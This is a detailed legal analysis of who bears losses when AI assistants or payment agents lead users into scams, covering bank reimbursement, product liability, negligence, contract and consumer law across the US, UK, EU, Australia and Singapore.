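Banks may also find it harder to use their warnings as a defence. If the agent dismissed a warning without showing it to the user, the user can hardly have ignored it through gross negligence. None of the four duties in the consumer standard of caution forbids using an agent, and banks are not supposed to add others, which weakens any argument that leaving an agent to handle warnings was itself careless.

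American and British victims can therefore have opposite incentives in describing what happened. An American gets money back only if the payment was unauthorised. A British user who shared a passcode may do better if the payment was authorised, because sharing it can count against them under the rules on unauthorised payments but not under the reimbursement rules. Both should give the bank the exact instruction they gave the agent, since a vague account makes it easier for the bank to choose the less generous rule.

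The agent's involvement matters much less if it buys from the cloned shop in Case C. Goodwin points out that US credit card customers can still dispute charges for undelivered goods when an agent placed the order.

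## Claiming from the AI company

A claim against the AI company matters most to people who can't recover their money from a bank. In Case A, these are Americans, who normally bear the whole $10,000 loss, and British customers who sent the money through their own crypto accounts. A British victim reimbursed by their bank has at most £100 left to claim, because nobody can recover the same loss twice. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered an AI company to compensate a user for money lost to a scam, so both sides must argue from general rules and from cases about other kinds of harm.

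A lawyer would probably look at product liability first, because it can make a company pay without proof of carelessness. Negligence and misrepresentation come next, followed by contract and consumer protection law.

### Whether an assistant is a product

Strict product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. US courts developed it for physical goods and have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Courts have also been reluctant to apply strict liability to information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. An AI company would argue that its assistant's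 statement vouching for an investment firm is not a product either.

Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot, had more success suing its maker, Character Technologies. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued that software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The case settled before an appeal court could review the ruling, according to Scenarica's *The Warning Label*, so other judges need not follow it.

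A California judge took a narrower view of what counts as a product in a case against social media companies. In October 2023 the judge dismissed the product liability claims against Meta and other platforms but let the negligence claim proceed, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A case can therefore continue on negligence even if the plaintiffs lose the argument about what counts as a product.

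More rulings on chatbots are likely. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers asked a California court to coordinate eight lawsuits against OpenAI, and others have since followed. The National Law Review lists the usual claims in such cases as strict liability, negligence, failure to warn and breach of state consumer protection laws. But these lawsuits are about deaths and damage to mental health, so even a clear ruling that ChatGPT is a product would not settle how courts should treat money lost to fraud.

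### Defective design and failure to warn

If a court accepts that the assistant is a product, the victim must then show that it was defective. American states use two main tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, the victim has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Under the consumer expectations test, the product must have been less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

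In Case A, the obvious alternative design is an assistant that checks the regulator's register and warning list before it vouches for a firm, and tells the user when it can't verify one. The Fractl test supports the victim's case, because one of the nine models identified the invented company as unverifiable. The AI company would answer that a more suspicious assistant would also flag honest firms. In Adnan and colleagues' tests, a single call to a model caught 94.5 per cent of scams and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless conversations. At those rates, if 10 in every 1,000 firms that users ask about are frauds, the assistant would flag about nine frauds and 66 honest firms. The victim can reply that "I can't verify this firm" does an honest firm much less harm than "this is a scam".

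Users' expectations depend partly on what the company has told them. A company that advertises its assistant as a way to check suspicious messages will find it harder to argue that users should not expect reliable answers.

A victim claiming failure to warn would argue that a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes is too general, because the company knew that an assistant may reassure a user who has described only part of the fraudster's approach. The victim must also show that a better warning would have changed their decision. This may be difficult, since students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who got no feedback kept following an unreliable assistant even though they rated it as less accurate. The same finding supports the design claim, because the company has more reason to change the answers themselves if warnings have little effect.

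### The rule against recovering pure economic loss

Most American states apply some version of the economic loss rule, which bars product liability claims for financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), reasoning that contracts and warranties are the better way to allocate purely financial risks. Courts also worry about unlimited liability, because one mistake in a widely used product can cost many people money.

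In Case A, the victim lost $10,000 but suffered no injury or property damage, so the product liability claim would probably fail at this point. A victim who became clinically depressed after the fraud might be able to claim for treatment and lost earnings, but probably not for the $10,000, because the illness did not cause that loss.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

American courts are divided on whether software is a product, but the EU has settled the question. Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), makes software a product whether the user installs it or reaches it through the cloud. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, along with any company that puts its own brand on the product. It also covers free products supplied in the course of business, such as a free chatbot.

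Money lost to a scam, however, is not among the kinds of damage it covers. Article 6 gives a right to compensation for only three:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to or destruction of property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

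Even if money counts as property, a fraudster who receives a transfer has not damaged or destroyed it. Recital 24, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, also gives pure economic loss as an example of damage that should not trigger liability by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for AI agents and contrasts it with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who share their login with an agent will bear the losses.

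The directive could still cover other losses from the same fraud. Suppose an assistant confirms a fake helpline, as Meta AI did for Dave Gaudreau, and the person who answers persuades the caller to install software that wipes their family photos and empties their bank account. The cost of recovering the photos is a type of damage the directive covers, but the stolen money is not. Even for the photos, the company could cite recital 13, which says that information is not a product. The victim would reply that the answer came from running software, not a stored file.

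Because of this exclusion, scam victims who lose only money can't use several of the directive's rules that help claimants. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also ease the burden of proof when the technology makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to establish. Companies can't use contract terms to limit their liability, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce it. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so, and an assistant sold as a scam checker is analogous.

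National governments cannot extend the directive to cover pure economic loss, because it does not allow them to make its rules stricter or weaker. They can still allow claims for it under other laws, such as negligence or contract law.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). An assistant launched earlier stays under the old directive until an update substantially modifies it, which makes it a new product. Victims and companies may therefore disagree about whether a particular model upgrade was a substantial modification. Many countries will also miss the deadline. Twelve had only drafts in September, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026), and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

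### The UK's Consumer Protection Act

The UK's strict liability rules are narrower still. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. The statement isn't binding, but courts have cited the taskforce's earlier ones. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the taskforce's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into physical goods, such as robots, but is unlikely to cover pure software. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland differs because it must implement the new EU directive.

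| Law | Is a standalone assistant a product? | Damage covered | The 10,000 in Case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state law | Unsettled | Usually injury and damage to other property | Normally excluded |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Yes | Injury, property and personal data | Excluded |
| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Probably not | Death, injury and private property | Excluded |

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the 1987 Act, including its treatment of software. Adding software to the Act without changing the kinds of damage it covers would make no difference to Case A.

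### Negligence and negligent misrepresentation

Negligence claims can cover purely financial loss, but only in limited circumstances. English law requires a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility towards the other. The leading case, Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), closely resembles Case A. An advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy, the bank gave a favourable reference, and the agency lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords accepted that a careless reference could make a bank liable, but the agency lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

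Many American courts follow a similar rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law. A business that carelessly supplies false information for others to use in transactions can be liable for their financial losses, but only if it meant to guide those people in that kind of transaction. Courts have generally protected publishers from claims by their readers. In Daniel v. Dow Jones (1987), an investor blamed his losses on a misleading report from a computerised news service he subscribed to. A New York court dismissed the claim because he had no special relationship with the company.

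A central question in Case A is therefore whether a user of an AI assistant is more like a newspaper's reader or an adviser's client. The AI company, like a publisher, offers the same service to millions of people and doesn't know what each will do with it. But the assistant wrote its answer in Case A for one person, who had asked about one payment.

The best-known chatbot ruling went in the customer's favour. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), it wrongly told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent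 misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not expect Moffatt to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

Gardiner Roberts' *Who Is Liable When An AI Chatbot Tells A Customer To Phone A Scammer?* (2024) applies this reasoning to Gaudreau and concludes that Meta would presumptively be liable for harm caused by his reliance on its assistant. The law firm also suggests that Canadian companies' liability for chatbot errors is potentially limitless. One small-claims decision gives limited support for these conclusions, because it does not bind other courts and concerned a company's statements about its own prices.

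### Statements about a company's own business and about strangers

Air Canada set its own fares and could easily have made sure its chatbot described them correctly. The AI company in Case A has no connection with the investment firm and can learn about it only from outside sources, some of which the fraudster may have written.

English law also requires the statement to be made by or on behalf of a legal person, and no English court has decided whether a chatbot can make a statement on its owner's behalf. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT)'s view that a company may be liable if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf or represents that its statements are correct. Under the UKJT's draft statement, summarised in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, a developer is generally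 liable only if it knows that someone is likely to act on the information for a known purpose. The developer of a general assistant is therefore much less exposed to liability than the developer of a specialised one.

| Assistant and subject | Does the company present the answer as its own? | Could it easily check the answer? | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot on Air Canada's fares | Yes | Yes | Strong, and the customer won |
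| Meta AI on a Facebook helpline number | Arguably | Yes | Fairly strong |
| A paid scam-checking app on an investment firm | Probably | Partly, from registers and fraud reports | Moderate |
| A general assistant on an investment firm (Case A) | Usually not | Partly | Weak |

The victim in Case A has two ways to narrow the gap. They may have told the assistant exactly what they were about to do, for example by writing "I'm sending them £10,000 tonight, are they genuine?" The company will say none of its staff saw the message. But according to HSF Kramer, a developer may be liable to a group of people, such as website visitors, without knowing about the particular user or exactly what the chatbot told them.

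The company may also have known that many people use its assistant to check for scams. In an October 2025 report on misuse, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. A company that publishes such an estimate can't easily claim that the use in Case A was unexpected.

Even if the company owed a duty of care, the victim must prove that it was careless, and a wrong answer alone does not prove that. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host had not shown what a reasonably careful company would have done differently. Walters was a defamation case, but a scam victim would need the same kind of evidence. For example, the victim might show that the company knew from its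 own tests that the assistant often vouched for fake firms, and released it without a fix that competitors already used. The victim must also show that they probably would not have paid if the assistant had given a good answer.

Duty is easier to establish in Case B. Someone who lets an agent pay on their behalf has entrusted it with a task the company built it to perform. Enyo Law reports the UKJT's view that developers and deployers would be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A payment agent could foreseeably pay a fraudster. The victim must still prove that the company was careless.

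### Contract claims by subscribers

A user who pays for an assistant has a contract with the AI company, and contract law has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to supply consumer services with reasonable care and skill. If an assistant counts as a service under the Act, a subscriber who relied on it could claim without proving a special relationship. The company can't exclude this duty, although it can try to limit how much it pays.

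The company could argue that the assistant is digital content, which falls under different rules, or that it provided the service carefully even though the answer was wrong. The subscriber's claim is untested, but it seems more promising than a free user's claim for negligence. In the US, contracts for assistants usually disclaim any promise that the answers are accurate, so a subscriber there has little to enforce.

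### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law covers what the company told customers about the assistant, not the assistant's answer. In the US, the FTC can act against deceptive claims. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate when tests found it was 53 per cent accurate on general text. Adnan and colleagues' scam detector was far less accurate when it saw only the last few messages of a conversation. A company that advertised a scam checker's accuracy on full conversations to people who would paste in a single message could be accused of deception.

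Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and since the Supreme Court's decision in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the agency has had less power to recover money for consumers. Most state consumer protection laws let individuals sue. Some, such as those of Massachusetts and Texas, allow a court to double or triple the damages in certain cases and order the company to pay the consumer's lawyer, which could make a lawyer willing to take a $10,000 claim. The victim must usually show that a misleading statement about the assistant contributed to the loss, so someone who never saw the advertising has a weak case.

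State attorneys general can also sue. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to decide for itself that a company has misled consumers, fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate them. Public enforcement costs the victim nothing, but an agency is unlikely to act over one person's loss. It would be more interested in evidence that an assistant had misled many users in the same way.

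### The fraudster's crime as a defence

The AI company will argue that the fraudster, not the assistant, took the money. Courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation. OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented it.

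That argument is weaker in Case A, because the user was the victim and had asked about the crime that followed. In Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held him liable because theft was the risk he should have guarded against. The American Restatement contains a similar principle. If someone has a duty to answer "is this a scam?" carefully, the scam itself can hardly excuse a careless answer.

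The defence is stronger when fraudsters manipulate the assistant, for example by planting web pages that make it recommend a cloned shop, as may have happened in Case C. The UKJT thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by criminals unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developers had a power to prevent the misuse and failed to use it when they should have. A company that left a fake shop in its results after several reports would be in a much worse position than one that had never heard of the shop.

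### The victim's own carelessness

A victim's carelessness can defeat or reduce a claim. A claim for negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance, so it fails if the victim had no good reason to trust the assistant's answer. A victim who relied on the answer reasonably but should have checked further may recover less.

Suppose a court finds the victim in Case A 30 per cent responsible for the loss. An English court would normally award £7,000, and many American courts would award $7,000. A victim who was 60 per cent responsible would recover $4,000 in California but nothing in Texas, where anyone more than half responsible loses the claim. A British bank could not make the same deduction under the reimbursement rules, because ordinary carelessness doesn't affect the refund.

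Courts will probably be more lenient with individuals than with businesses. Enyo Law notes that the UKJT thinks a non-commercial user is less likely to be found contributorily negligent, and Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* adds that it will matter how far the user verified the output. In Case A, the victim could have searched the financial regulator's public register for free in a few minutes. The victim's best reply is that asking the assistant was their way of checking.

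### Disclaimers, liability caps and arbitration

Disclaimers can make it harder to show that the company assumed responsibility, as in Hedley Byrne, or that the user's reliance was reasonable. In Walters, the court took account of OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* says that a court may also consider whether a chatbot was well known to hallucinate (invent facts).

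A British court can disregard an unfair disclaimer in a consumer contract. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1989), a surveyor who valued a modest house for a mortgage lender could not use a disclaimer to avoid liability to the buyer. The House of Lords took into account that buyers of such houses commonly relied on these valuations and had paid for them. A similar argument is weaker for users of a free chatbot, who paid nothing and could have consulted the register. It is stronger for subscribers, and will become stronger still if most people come to use assistants for this purpose.

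Terms of use often cap what the company will pay. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American users limited its liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A free user in Case A could recover at most $100, and a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, or 2.4 per cent of the loss. American courts often enforce such caps against claims for ordinary negligence, but usually not against claims for fraud or gross negligence. A UK court could refuse to apply a cap it found unfair.

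The same terms required arbitration for most disputes, with an exception for small claims courts, and barred class actions. US courts generally enforce arbitration clauses, so a ruling on a case like Case A may never become public. Since terms change, a victim should save the version that applied on the day of the conversation.

Small claims courts may be the most practical option. In California, individuals can claim up to $12,500. In England and Wales, the small claims track takes claims of up to £10,000, and the loser usually doesn't pay the winner's legal costs. But a party can normally recover no more than £750 for an expert's fees, which would not pay for a serious examination of an AI model. The case over Air Canada's chatbot was easier to judge because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own website.

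### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects US online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Search engines rely on it when their results link to harmful websites. The protection does not cover content that the company helped to create, so whether it covers an assistant's answer depends on where the answer came from.

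In Case A, the assistant wrote the sentence vouching for the firm. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on Google's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text that AI generates, though this was not a ruling. The AI company has a better argument for protection if the assistant only quoted the firm's website, as in "the company states that it is regulated". Case C is closer to an ordinary search, because the assistant linked to a shop that someone else had built. Even there, the victim could sue over the assistant's own words, such as a claim that the site was the retailer's official shop.

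Companies have also relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech. In the Garcia case, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. The case settled, so the question remains open for other courts.

### Bills and withdrawn proposals

In September 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue over defective ones. As introduced, the bill appears to count financial injury as harm. In Case A, covering financial injury would matter more than calling AI a product, because the economic loss rule is the main obstacle there. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law on AI product liability.

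More recent proposals focus on cyberattacks. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. A law limited to misuse would not cover cases where an assistant gave an honest user a wrong answer. California has made a smaller change that does apply to such cases. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself there by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, which rules out the kind of argument Air Canada made.

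The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have been more useful to scam victims than the EU's product liability rules. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims under national law, and it was not limited to injury and property damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems, but it doesn't give someone who lost money a right to compensation.

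## Laws that make other companies share scam losses

The UK makes only banks reimburse victims of authorised fraud, and for now it plans only to collect data on the platforms where scams begin. The EU, Australia and Singapore have rules that can make online platforms, telecoms companies or both pay. None of these rules mentions AI assistants, and an AI company would currently pay nothing under them in Case A. The victim would usually bear the whole 10,000, unless a bank or another regulated company had broken a specific duty.

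The main reason to make other companies share scam losses is that so many scams begin on their services and the sums are large. The Payments Association (2026), which represents payment firms, puts fraudulent bank transfers in the European Economic Area at €2.2 billion to €2.5 billion a year.

### The EU's refund for bank impersonation

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal in November 2025, and the agreed wording is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to the Portugal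 Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

Article 59 entitles consumers to a refund if a fraudster deceives them by posing as their bank through "communication channels attributed to" that bank. Victims must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal. It can refuse only if it proves that the victim committed fraud or was grossly negligent. Unlike the UK rules, the article sets no excess or cap.

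Under Article 59, if a caller whose number shows up as the bank's persuades a customer to move €10,000 to a "safe account", the bank owes the customer €10,000. The victim in Case A gets nothing under Article 59 because the fraudster posed as an investment firm. The article also doesn't cover fraudsters who pose as a relative, a courier or a police officer.

An assistant's mistake could affect whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Suppose someone asks an assistant for their bank's helpline, gets a fraudster's number, calls it, and sends €10,000 as instructed. The customer can say that the assistant attributed the number to the bank, and the bank can reply that the number was never its own. The regulation's introduction extends the refund to scams that use fake copies of a bank's website or app but doesn't mention fake phone numbers, which helps the bank.

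The same introduction explains why the right is so narrow. A refund for every fraudulent payment would cost payment firms a great deal and might create moral hazard, meaning that customers would take less care because someone else would bear the loss. But the victim in Case A can still recover if one of the banks failed in any of these ways:

- the sending bank had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and did not suspend the payment;
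- either bank failed to monitor the payment for signs of fraud;
- the receiving bank released the money despite clear and incontrovertible signs of fraud.

The banks have to prove that they complied, so a victim should ask the sending bank for evidence that both banks monitored the payment. A bank that can't provide this evidence must refund the money. An unusual payment does not by itself give the bank justified reasons to suspect fraud, so a first transfer of €10,000 to a new payee may not be enough.

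Member states may also give customers more generous refund rights, so the outcome of Case A could come to depend on the country.

### When a website host must repay the bank

Article 78 lets a bank that has refunded a customer recover the money from a hosting service, a company that stores other people's content, such as a social network or website host. The bank must show that illegal content on the service led to the payment and that the host is not protected by the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. That law protects a host from liability for illegal content if it did not know about the content and removed it promptly after finding out.

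A bank that traces a fraud to an online page must notify the host. A sufficiently clear notice gives the host knowledge of the fraud, which ends its protection from liability. Suppose a fake banking site deceives 25 customers before the host receives a notice and another 15 while the host ignores it, and each customer loses €2,000. The banks refund all €80,000. They can recover from the host the €30,000 lost after the notice, but they bear the other €50,000. If the host had removed the site at once, it would have owed nothing. The regulation does not require hosts to search for scams.

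A recent Polish case shows how this might work. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a woman who was selling something online and followed a link from a supposed buyer to a copy of her bank's website. The thief used her login to take about €700. The court held that, under current law, the bank must refund her immediately even if it thinks she was grossly negligent, and may claim the money back from her afterwards. Under the new regulation, a bank with justified suspicions of gross negligence could take up to 15 business days to investigate before deciding whether to refund her. But if it refunded the €700, it could then claim the money from the host of the fake page if the host had known about the page and left it up.

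An earlier draft from Parliament would have made platforms and telecoms companies share the cost if they failed to remove fraudulent content after a payment firm notified them. ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank, objected that this would shift responsibility to industries that don't process payments. According to the law firm Freshfields, the negotiators dropped specific liability rules for large technical service providers and kept only the banks' claim against hosts. In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, Parliament's negotiator, René Repasi, still called the deal a win because some platforms will have to repay banks.

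The claim against hosts under Article 78 covers only refunds for unauthorised payments and bank impersonation. If a bank has to refund the victim in Case A because it failed to monitor the payment, it can't use the article to pass the cost to the site that hosted the fake firm's page. The article also doesn't cover a card refund for the boots that never arrived in Case C. But if the criminal then used the customer's card details elsewhere, those payments would be unauthorised, and the host of the cloned shop might have to pay.

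Victims can't claim from a host under Article 78. They would have to rely on national law or on their right under the Digital Services Act to damages for losses caused by a breach of that Act.

The regulation also requires very large platforms and search engines to ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, and to use their best efforts to check it. This could keep the fake firm in Case A from advertising, but the regulation doesn't provide compensation for victims if a platform fails to ask. On public enforcement, PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission accused Meta on 3 December of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. Any fine would go to the public purse.

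### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia makes companies pay when they fail to take reasonable steps against scams. The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 requires regulated companies to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams connected with their services, and to have governance arrangements for doing so. A company must also act on "actionable scam intelligence", which it has once there are reasonable grounds for it to suspect a scam.

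The duties apply only to sectors that the responsible minister designates. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms as the first three, and limited the platform category to social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. It planned to designate them from mid-2026 and to add detailed codes for each sector later, so a victim should check which duties were in force on the day of the payment.

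No company has to reimburse the victim automatically. The victim first complains to a regulated company and can then go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an independent ombudsman that the government chose to handle complaints about all three sectors. The victim can also sue for losses caused by a breach of the duties. If several companies are at fault, a court divides the loss according to each one's responsibility.

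Suppose the victim in Case A found the fake investment firm through an advert on a social network. The network had ignored several reports about the advert, and the bank had skipped a check that its code required. A court that held the bank 60 per cent responsible and the network 40 per cent would order the bank to pay A$6,000 and the network A$4,000. If both had taken reasonable steps, the victim would bear the full A$10,000.

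Fines can be much larger than the compensation. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine is more than A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or 30 per cent of its turnover during the breach, whichever is greatest. A company therefore has a reason to comply even if few victims complain.

### Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework

Singapore's rules cover fewer scams but are much more precise about who pays. The country's financial and telecoms regulators issued the Shared Responsibility Framework as guidelines, which took effect on 16 December 2024. The framework applies when someone follows a phishing link to a fake website or app and enters their account details, which a fraudster then uses to make an unauthorised payment.

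Banks and the larger e-wallet providers must:

- impose a 12-hour delay on high-risk actions after a customer activates a new digital security token;
- send real-time alerts about token activations, high-risk actions and outgoing payments;
- let customers report fraud and freeze their accounts at any time;
- block or hold payments that rapidly drain a large account.

The last duty applies to accounts that hold at least S$50,000 and lose more than half their balance within 24 hours, so a theft of S$10,000 from an account holding S$60,000 would not trigger it. Telecoms companies must accept text messages with a sender name only from authorised firms, and must filter out messages that contain known phishing links.

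The victim reports the loss to the bank, which assesses the claim. The table shows who would bear a S$10,000 loss.

| Who broke a duty | Bank pays | Telecoms company pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | S$10,000 | S$0 | S$0 |
| The telecoms company | S$0 | S$10,000 | S$0 |
| Both | S$10,000 | S$0 | S$0 |
| Neither | S$0 | S$0 | S$10,000 |

The bank is the first to bear losses because it looks after the customer's money. If the bank and the telecoms company are both at fault, the bank bears the whole loss. This avoids disputes over how to split it, but gives the telecoms company less reason to guard against scams in which the bank is likely to have failed too.

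Case A is outside the framework because the customer authorised the payment. If the customer had instead asked an assistant for the bank's login page and followed its link to a fake page, the framework might apply. Either the bank or the customer would then bear the loss, because the telecoms company's duties concern only text messages.

### Case A and two similar frauds

The three regimes can produce very different results depending on whom the fraudster impersonated and who made the payment. The table assumes that the customer lost 10,000 in the local currency, reported it promptly and was not grossly negligent.

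| How the customer lost the money | EU, under the new regulation | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid a fake investment firm (Case A) | Customer bears it, unless a bank failed to monitor or stop the payment | Customer bears it, unless a regulated company broke a duty | Customer bears it |
| Sent it to someone posing as their bank | Bank pays all of it | Same as Case A | Customer bears it |
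| Entered a login on a fake banking site, and the fraudster took the money | Bank pays all but €50 at most | Depends on the rules for unauthorised payments and on whether a regulated company broke a duty | Bank, telecoms company or customer, in that order |

A British customer would normally bear no more than £100 of the loss in any of these cases. An assistant's reassurance does not create a right to a refund under any of the three regimes, because refunds depend on how the fraud worked and what the regulated companies did.

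### Whether an assistant is a platform

Whether EU law treats an AI company as a host for a scam loss depends on which part of its service caused the loss. The Digital Services Act defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". An online platform is a host that also makes this information available to the public. In Case A, the assistant, not a user, wrote the sentence vouching for the investment firm, so the company does not appear to be a host for that sentence, even if it stores the conversation.

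This is also true of a social network's assistant. Meta hosts what people post on Facebook, but Meta AI generated the answer it gave Dave Gaudreau about a fake helpline.

An assistant that searches the web is more like a search engine, which the Act defines as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a search engine as very large. A designated search engine must check financial advertisers under the new regulation, and must also assess and reduce risks such as the spread of fraudulent content. Designation doesn't make the company repay banks, because Article 78 applies only to hosts.

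| What the AI company provides | Closest category in EU law | Would it owe the bank under Article 78? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer vouching for a firm (Case A) | Probably none | No |
| Links found through a web search (Case C) | Search engine | No |
| A custom chatbot that a fraudster publishes on the company's service | Host, and probably an online platform | Possibly, if the company knew about it and left it up |
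| An agent that starts payments from a bank account (Case B) | Possibly a payment initiation provider | Possibly, under the separate rules for payment firms |

The third row could matter more as AI companies let users publish their own chatbots. If a fraudster published one that posed as a bank's helpdesk, and the company left it up after a bank reported it, the bank would have a claim much like the one it has against the host of a fake website.

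An AI company that falls outside the definition of a host also loses a host's protection from claims over content it didn't know about. The regulation leaves banks' other claims against online services to national law. A bank could therefore sue the AI company for negligence without first sending it a notice, although it would have the same difficulty establishing duty and causation as a victim would. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not help the bank, because it excludes purely financial losses.

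In Australia, none of the three kinds of regulated platform clearly includes a standalone AI assistant. The search category covers only paid adverts, so it excludes unpaid recommendations of a fake shop in an AI summary. The position of an assistant inside a messaging app is less clear, because a victim could argue that it is part of a regulated messaging service. The minister could designate AI assistants as a new sector without another Act of Parliament. Singapore's framework applies only to financial firms and telecoms companies, so regulators would have to rewrite it to include assistants.

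### Whether a notice can work for a generated answer

A notice under the Digital Services Act identifies a particular item, usually by its web address. Once the host removes a fake banking page, nobody else can lose money through it. An assistant's answer normally has no address and only one reader, so deleting it after that reader has discovered the fraud and reported the answer protects nobody.

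A more useful notice would identify the fraudster's website, phone number, company name or bank account. The AI company could then block the website in live search results and make the assistant warn anyone who asked about the firm. This would work well in Case C, where the assistant links to a particular cloned shop, but less well in Case A if the fraudster changed the firm's name every few weeks, because each new name would need a new notice.

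Banks are well placed to send such notices, but they may not know that an assistant was involved. The new regulation requires them to notify hosts of fraudulent content but doesn't require them to tell AI companies about fake firms. A bank that never asks what persuaded the customer has no reason to contact the AI company, and the assistant may keep vouching for the same firm.

It would also be hard to decide whether the company had complied. A web page is either available or not, but an assistant may warn users correctly most of the time and still make mistakes. Suppose an investigator asks about a reported firm 200 times in different words, and the assistant vouches for it in 6 answers. The company might have made a reasonable effort, but that is little help to users who get one of the wrong answers. A duty to take reasonable steps, as in Australia, would suit an assistant better than a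 duty to remove content.

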